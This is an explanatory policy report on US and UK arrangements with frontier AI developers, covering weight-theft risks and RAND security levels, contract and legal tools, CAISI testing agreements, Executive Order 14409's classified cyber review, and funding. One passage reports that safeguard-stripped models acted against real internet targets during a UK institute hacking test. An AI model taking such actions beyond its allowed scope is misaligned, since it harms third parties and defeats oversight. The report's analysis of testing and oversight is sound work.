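# Public-private partnerships for AI data sharing and state capacity, and government contracts as a means to better security at frontier AI developers

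## What governments need from AI developers, and what a contract can require

A public-private partnership for artificial intelligence (AI) is a standing arrangement in which a public body and one or more companies pool resources or information for a shared purpose, with or without payment. The partners may share unreleased models, government records, technical staff or warnings about hackers. Governments also buy from AI companies and lease property to them, and they can make security practices a condition of these deals. Frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models, know more about those models than governments do, and they hold files that foreign intelligence services want to steal. Contracts can push developers to protect these files, while partnerships can build state capacity, which is a government's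 own ability to understand a technology and act on it, through its staff, tools, data and authority. Most of these companies and most of the relevant contracts are American, so the subject mainly concerns US law and agencies.

### What each side holds, and why it hesitates to share

Developers learn what a model can do before outsiders do, and some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 and said the company routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls for a public risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis within 30 days of the company deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater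 risks of certain kinds. Officials who depend on these publications get information late, and only what the company chooses to include.

Incidents are even harder to see from outside. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its models for outside contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) called this the most serious item in the company's August risk report. About 50,000 people had access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of what they would have caught, so the company missed the gap for eleven months. Its later review of stored transcripts found no worrying misuse.

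Developers also see how people use their products. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes six months of hacking operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists used the company's Claude models. The developer can read the attacker's instructions to the model, while an agency investigating the same attack usually starts with evidence from the victim.

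A government with its own testers can sometimes get evidence about a model before the developer has reviewed it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with their normal safeguards removed. In ten of the runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report in mid-August.

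Governments hold things that developers cannot easily get elsewhere. Agencies keep health, tax and scientific records that no company could assemble. National laboratories run very large computers, federal land has room for data centers, and federal agencies are large customers. The scarcest item is probably classified intelligence about attackers. RAND (2024), a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*. Many of the national security specialists it consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so a company that studies only published cases will underestimate its opponents. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that agencies could also let developers use their personnel vetting and their penetration testing, in which testers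 attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Developers and agencies both have reasons to withhold information. A developer that shares test results risks leaking trade secrets and may give evidence to a future regulator or litigant. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its risk reports for reasons of intellectual property, privacy, legal duty and public safety. Its August report lists ten controls that protect its models and redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. Sharing the model itself creates another copy, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways thieves can gain access. Agencies worry about exposing intelligence sources, violating privacy law and favoring one company over its competitors. Many engineers at AI companies also lack security clearances, so an agency often cannot lawfully brief the person who would fix a problem.

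### Why model weights are worth stealing

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without its developer, and so without the developer's filters and monitoring. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief would get the product of that spending and of the data and research behind it. RAND found that, besides the weights, the thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, which is its structure before training. In 2024, RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

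Frontier weights fill terabytes, so copying them is slower and easier to notice than copying a design document. Even so, by 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered.

Other companies already try to copy leading models by legal or semi-legal means. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of this, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic's August risk report concludes from the company's own countermeasures that stealing the weights becomes relatively easier as developers check customers more closely and make distillation harder.

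Thieves could also steal methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A person can pass on some of this knowledge in a brief conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they are a large file that few people need to read in full.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the later debate uses the security scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report sorts attackers into five categories by resources and capabilities, and defines a security level for each as the protection needed to withstand attackers in that category. The levels are cumulative, so a system at security level 4 (SL4) has all the measures of the levels below.

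| Level | Attackers it should withstand | One measure at that level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying |
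| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND listed 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an intruder full remote control of a device. Others take the resources of a state, such as a large stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor has not yet discovered. Several have little to do with computers, such as bribery, extortion and placing a spy among the job applicants. The experts judged eight of the 38 infeasible for the three weakest categories of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. An attacker can reach the weights through any one group of routes, so extra spending against one group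 does not make up for a gap in another. RAND's benchmarks therefore call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

These levels are easier to write into a contract because RAND built in standards that federal buyers already use. SL3 includes the highest level of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity. SL4 includes the "High" standard of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which authorizes cloud services for federal use. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of top secret compartmented information.

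RAND's benchmarks are less helpful for writing contracts because RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and because its experts agreed less about the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. An official who wrote "SL4" into a contract would still have to decide what an auditor should check.

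### How secure the developers are

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that it would probably take help from the national security community. Developers still had not reached SL5 by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's protections at that time, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), aimed to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They included two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing bandwidth and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. They did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic said in the August risk report that no frontier AI developer meets that higher standard. The protections are roughly equivalent to SL3 on RAND's scale at best, since SL3 also covers insiders.

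In April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. These measures are sensible, but they are rather basic and come late for a company that expects foreign intelligence services to target it.

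Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of July 1, 2027 for making a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks, the core of RAND's SL5, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and planned to run some models in them soon, but had postponed the matching physical security. It declines to promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

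In its policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could stand in for scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. But it will not commit to that standard unilaterally. It argues that if one developer stops to strengthen its defenses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Whether this is an honest account of a collective problem or a convenient excuse, it implies that voluntary promises will stop short of SL4, and that an outside requirement that also applied to competitors could remove the objection.

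Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to steer. He disclosed that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. So the company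 considered its existing protection too weak for the model it was about to build. It also chose the standard itself and will decide when it has met that standard.

Nearly all of this comes from one company's account of itself. For the rest of the industry, RAND wrote in its 2026 report that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels, which is an informed guess rather than an audit finding.

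### Six legal forms

An agency that wants better information or security from an AI developer must choose a legal form for the arrangement, and that choice determines what the agency can do if the developer does not deliver.

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. It suits an early relationship, when neither side knows what it will need. A cooperative research and development agreement lets a federal laboratory work with a company on joint research. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the company. The law also allows the laboratory to keep certain results confidential for up to five years, which matters to a company worried about public-records requests.

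Ordinary procurement contracts, which governments use to buy goods and services, are subject to many rules on competition, pricing, audits and standard terms. Congress has let some agencies, above all the Pentagon, avoid most of those rules by using "other transaction" agreements, often for prototypes. The parties negotiate most terms from scratch, which attracts companies that have never sold to the government. But it also means that an agreement includes a security requirement only if somebody asks for one.

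A grant pays for work that serves a public purpose rather than something the agency wants for its own use. Under a lease, the agency lets a company use its land or buildings, usually for rent, and can attach conditions to that use.

| Form | Does it bind? | Who can enforce it? | Usual time to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually not | Nobody in court; either side can walk away | Days to weeks |
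| Cooperative research agreement | Yes | Either party, in practice mostly by ending the work | Weeks to months |
| Procurement contract | Yes | The agency, by withholding payment or terminating; the company, by claiming money owed | Months, sometimes over a year; weeks for an order under an existing contract |
| Other transaction agreement | Yes | Either party, under the dispute terms they negotiated | Often two to four months |
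| Grant | Yes, once the recipient accepts the money | The agency, by stopping or recovering funds | Several months |
| Lease | Yes | The agency as landlord, the company as tenant | Months to years |

Agreements that can be signed quickly are generally weak. An official who needs access to a model next week will probably sign a memorandum, and will then depend on the company's goodwill.

### How a contract differs from a regulation

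A regulation applies to every company within its scope, while a contract binds only the companies that sign it. A developer that sells nothing to the government therefore has no obligations under a purchasing clause, however dangerous its models are. Mitch and colleagues point out in their comparison of compliance regimes that a security condition on federal sales also cannot be too strict, because developers can respond by not selling.

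Contracts also expire, and the US government can normally terminate a procurement contract for its own convenience. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the security duties end with the contract, even though the weights are still as attractive to thieves as before.

A contract can be quick and specific. An agency can pay one company to adopt one practice and revise the terms at renewal, all without a vote in Congress. How much it can ask for depends on how much the company wants the sale. The agency also has less leverage when it depends on a model, since officials may waive a security term rather than lose the product. Requiring every seller to accept the same term would partly answer Anthropic's objection to acting alone, but foreign developers and competitors that stay out of the federal market would still avoid the cost.

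Agencies rarely write such terms from scratch. They use contract clauses, which are standard terms that appear in many contracts and that the seller must meet to win the work or be paid. A clause's scope matters as much as its strictness. Federal security clauses have mostly protected the government's own information on contractors' systems. A developer's model weights belong to the developer and may be stored on a training cluster that isn't used for the government's work, so a clause that doesn't mention them may do nothing to protect them.

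A developer may also keep its model weights on other companies' computers. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weight security is at most as good as that of the companies that supply its computing. It therefore questions whether Anthropic could withstand corporate spies at those companies, which it interprets Anthropic's policy as promising. That conclusion is open to dispute, but the premise is hard to argue with. Procurement law addresses the problem with flow-down clauses, which require a contractor to impose the same terms on its suppliers. The government has no contract with those suppliers, so it normally enforces the terms through the main contractor. When an agency buys a model through a cloud company or a reseller, the developer is itself the supplier, and the agency's security terms apply to it only if a flow-down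 clause passes them on.

An agency can demand audits to check compliance, but it will seldom know a developer's network as well as the staff do. US law has an unusually strong tool for this problem, the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or makes a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The penalty is up to three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each false claim. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, generally 15 to 30 percent, so an engineer who knows that a certificate is false has a financial reason to report it.

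Precise security clauses are easier to enforce under the False Claims Act than a promise of "reasonable security", which is hard to prove false. If a developer certifies that its clusters block all outbound traffic by default, knowing that one does not, each monthly invoice it sends an agency could count as a false claim. However, the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. If the agency knew of the open cluster and kept paying, that would be strong evidence that the falsehood was not material.

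The act covers grants and other transaction agreements as well as ordinary purchases, because all of them pay out federal money. It is of little use for a memorandum of understanding or a cooperative research agreement that pays the company nothing. It also does not punish weak security in itself. A developer that keeps every promise in its contract has made no false claim, even if a foreign intelligence service steals its weights.

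## Testing models before release: agreements between US agencies and AI developers

US officials get access to unreleased AI models mainly through voluntary agreements between developers and a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. At least two of its agreements are memorandums of understanding. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the national security agencies to set up a separate review for models that could be powerful hacking tools.

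### Five agreements in under two years

The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The two companies agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. According to the 2024 announcement, as quoted by longform.social, the institute would work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier AI developer.

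The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its current mandate, which focuses on national security risks and foreign competitors. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match, and on May 5, 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson called the older partnerships "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Microsoft signed an agreement with the UK AI Security Institute at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes both agreements as joint work to test its frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety.

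Later in May, the Commerce Department's web page about the three new agreements disappeared. Its link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's general website, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department did not immediately explain the disappearance.

Meta was the most obvious company missing from these agreements. In June 2026, the White House publicly urged it to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Meta has since attended a White House meeting on the newer review process, and its chief executive signed a voluntary safety accord in September, but neither step commits the company to give CAISI a model.

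### What developers share and what they get back

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a public version refuses to write an attack program, testers learn little about whether it could write one. Without the refusals, they can measure what the model can do, and therefore what capabilities someone who stole its weights would get.

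Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the testing will take place in classified environments, while NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. In a classified environment, evaluators can use secret knowledge of how real attackers work. The public announcement does not specify whether developers hand over the weights, which would create another copy to protect, or let officials use the model on company servers.

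Staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists convened by CAISI to work on AI and national security. A memorandum with one office can therefore bring in expertise from agencies that have no agreement with the developer.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This count doesn't indicate how often the testers found serious problems, or whether a developer ever postponed a release because of an evaluation.

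The best evidence of a practical benefit dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of specific security improvements they had made because of research and evaluations that CAISI carried out with the UK AI Security Institute. NIST publicized both accounts in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). All the parties had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Even so, the companies were under no obligation to change anything, and admitting that government testers had found weaknesses in their products had a downside for them. The improvements concerned the security of AI systems in use, so we cannot tell from them whether either company's weights became harder to steal.

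CAISI's most prominent public reports since its renaming have been about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models that found shortcomings and security risks, and in May 2026 it published another of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These reports help American businesses decide which products to avoid. CAISI didn't need the agreements with American developers to produce them, since anyone can download DeepSeek's open models.

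Testing agreements with developers did not prepare the rest of the government for a more capable model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Anthropic had had a testing agreement with the government since 2024, but IFP reports that weeks after Mythos came out, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still had no access to it. CISA helps to defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services, and was perhaps the agency that most needed the model. IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI budget, so it had reason to emphasize the confusion.

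### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump responded on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies the lead. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a review process. The Pentagon acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects classified networks. Homeland Security acts through CISA. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

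The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also set a threshold on the benchmark, and a model that scores above it counts as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

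The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Pentagon officials. The phrase "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, to the designation of a particular model, or to both, but the usual reading is that the NSA director decides both.

Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which are mainly meant to protect the developer's model while officials have it. Under Section 3, developers are not asked to meet any standard for protecting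 their own weights.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The partners get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers have a similar model. Under another part of the order, the operators that could receive covered models include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A separate clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

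Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can skip the review, or take part and then release the model over the government's objections, without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked during a review would need another legal basis to sue, such as a nondisclosure agreement.

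This disclaimer limits only Section 3. Also in June 2026, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In July, OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Both companies might have cooperated even without the export controls on Anthropic's models. But a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review now knows that the government can also use export controls to keep a model off the market, and that Section 3's 30-day limit does not apply to them.

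A presidential memorandum of June 5 deals more directly with theft. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI technology. This help, which again depends on cooperation, could include shared information, joint testing and technical support.

### From request to release: an imaginary model

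Suppose a developer expects to finish a model with strong hacking skills in the spring of 2027 and decides to use the voluntary process. The order sets only one of the time limits below, and the other intervals are assumptions.

| Date | Step | What determines the timing |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The developer asks whether the model is a covered frontier model | The developer's choice |
| March 15 | The NSA director designates the model, which has passed the classified threshold | Assumed; the order sets no deadline |
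| March 22 | Both sides agree on confidentiality and security terms, and government access begins | Assumed |
| March 22 to April 21 | Agencies test the model, while officials and the developer choose trusted partners | The order's limit of 30 days |
| April 21 | The trusted partners get access and start repairing their systems | The developer's plan |
| May 21 | The developer releases the model to the public | Assumed; the developer's choice |

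The whole process takes 81 days, and the order governs 30 of them. Those 30 days come before the planned release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. In this example, the public gets the model a month after the partners do. If a developer shortened the partner stage to a day, hospitals and utilities would have almost no time to benefit from their early access.

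The government's access period ends on a date the developer has planned, so delays in designation can use it up. If the developer had already promised the model to its partners for March 31, the three weeks of preparation would leave officials nine days for testing. Unless the developer postponed, they would have to start with incomplete information.

If testers find a serious problem on April 20, Section 3 gives them no power to stop the partners from receiving the model the next day. The testers can explain the problem to the developer, which will probably want to fix it, and ask for more time. If the developer refuses, the government has to find another legal authority to act, as it did with export controls in June.

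### The framework that the White House kept private

The White House has not published the framework that contains the rules for this process. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold is also classified. The framework itself is unclassified, as *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) also noted. A White House official told Axios that this did not oblige the administration to broadcast it to everyone.

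On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, among others. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, and whether any foreign government could. This uncertainty affects American allies because their banks and power companies use much of the same software as American ones.

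The secrecy drew criticism. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" and objected to having secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. Large companies that have read the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller competitor may not know what to ask for. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that, judging from leaks, the framework seems to neglect many of the central concerns about AI safety.

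CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The government quickly released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November, the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

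CAISI also stopped publishing its own reports. In June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI was to continue evaluating models internally. Some officials complained that the order assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) may have since published at least one of CAISI's results. Its website lists a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 beside entries from July 2026.

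On June 26, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, supporting the NSA's role but asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The pause has therefore hindered a task the administration itself gave CAISI, which is to expose the weaknesses of Chinese models.

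### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that he prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

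- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

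The third layer could produce evidence the government doesn't have. If an auditor examined the controls at all six companies against a common standard, officials could compare them. But the accord leaves the standards to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to develop them. Mascellino describes no requirement that auditors report to an agency. The accord also sets no level of protection for model weights.

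Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text allows that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. To hold a company to the accord, an agency would have to write the same duties into a contract.

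### How much of the testing needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. A realistic test of hacking ability may use software flaws that the NSA knows about but vendors have not fixed, and publishing such a test would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on a published test, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores less meaningful. A public threshold would let a developer aim for a score just below it. Companies may also discuss a weakness more freely if they do not expect the government to publish it soon afterward.

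These arguments are much weaker for the framework. It is largely procedural: how a developer requests a review, how officials must protect the model and how companies become trusted partners. The administration could publish most of this and keep the tests and scores secret. Some passages might reveal too much about how the government handles models, but the administration could redact those.

Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the process concentrates too much authority in the NSA, because its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, outside experts have no way to notice. Choosing trusted partners without published criteria is also a problem, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and a company that is turned away cannot tell whether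 it was unqualified or merely unknown to the people choosing.

Liu's remedy keeps the benchmark classified. The Pentagon would designate federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofit research organizations that work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organization does.

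The Federation acknowledges that an assessor would add time and expense, but calls the cost "manageable" because the centers already have Pentagon contracts, facilities and staff. That is probably right about the facilities, but the assessors' hours would still cost money, and a review with at most 30 days for testing has little time for delays. The centers are also less independent than the proposal suggests, because although they would be free of the developers' influence, they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors in a benchmark, but it is less certain that they would tell an important sponsor its whole approach was wrong. Publishing criteria for partners looks like the easier half of the proposal, since it would cost little and reveal no secrets.

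Neither change would address the gaps left by voluntary participation. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order may miss important models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Better testing therefore also requires the government to secure its own systems well.

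### CAISI's budget and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts CAISI's working budget nearer $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Associated Press estimates that the UK's institute has about eight times CAISI's regular allocation. NIST officials list CAISI at $11.0 million in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) and propose to raise this to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027.

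| Proposal or estimate | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| House bill H.R. 9363, as a House committee approved it | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI that runs basic evaluations | $26 million |
| NIST's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| IFP's estimate for a CAISI able to do all its assigned work | $84 million |
| Estimate by Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | Close to $100 million |

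Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the bill's figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. IFP based its figures on the cost of each of CAISI's tasks and compared its staffing estimates with those of similar organizations. IFP's lower estimate is close to what NIST has requested, so even if Congress grants the full request, CAISI will have little capacity for work beyond basic evaluations and standards.

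NIST's budget slides don't include a headcount for CAISI, but we can roughly estimate one from IFP's assumptions that a technical employee's full cost is about $350,000 a year and that other overhead, outside experts and computing add roughly 30 percent. At those rates, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The real number could be higher if other agencies lend staff or many employees earn less. Either way, this is a small team for testing the models of five developers, several of which release new ones every few months, while also writing standards and watching Chinese competitors.

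The office has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days in the spring of 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The administration has since renamed the office again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money.

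Even with more money, the government might struggle to hire people who can test frontier models. Kratsios told Congress in July that such people could easily earn more at private companies. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", in which they would work for the government for a limited time.

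## Building expertise inside government: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Tech Force

CAISI has a small staff and gets help from specialists at other agencies. The British government has spent far more on a similar body, the UK AI Security Institute, and has staffed it with people from AI companies, universities and intelligence agencies. The US Tech Force, a newer program with a wider purpose, places technologists in many federal agencies for two years, mostly to build and protect the government's own systems.

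### How Britain built its institute

The institute goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls that the pace of AI development surprised even the three executives, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* report carried by The Star (2026). Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no power to regulate.

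UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say over how many years. Spread over four years, the money would raise the annual budget by nearly half. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so its staff can run large experiments on openly available models without asking a developer for server time.

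In May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the UK AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director that spring, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

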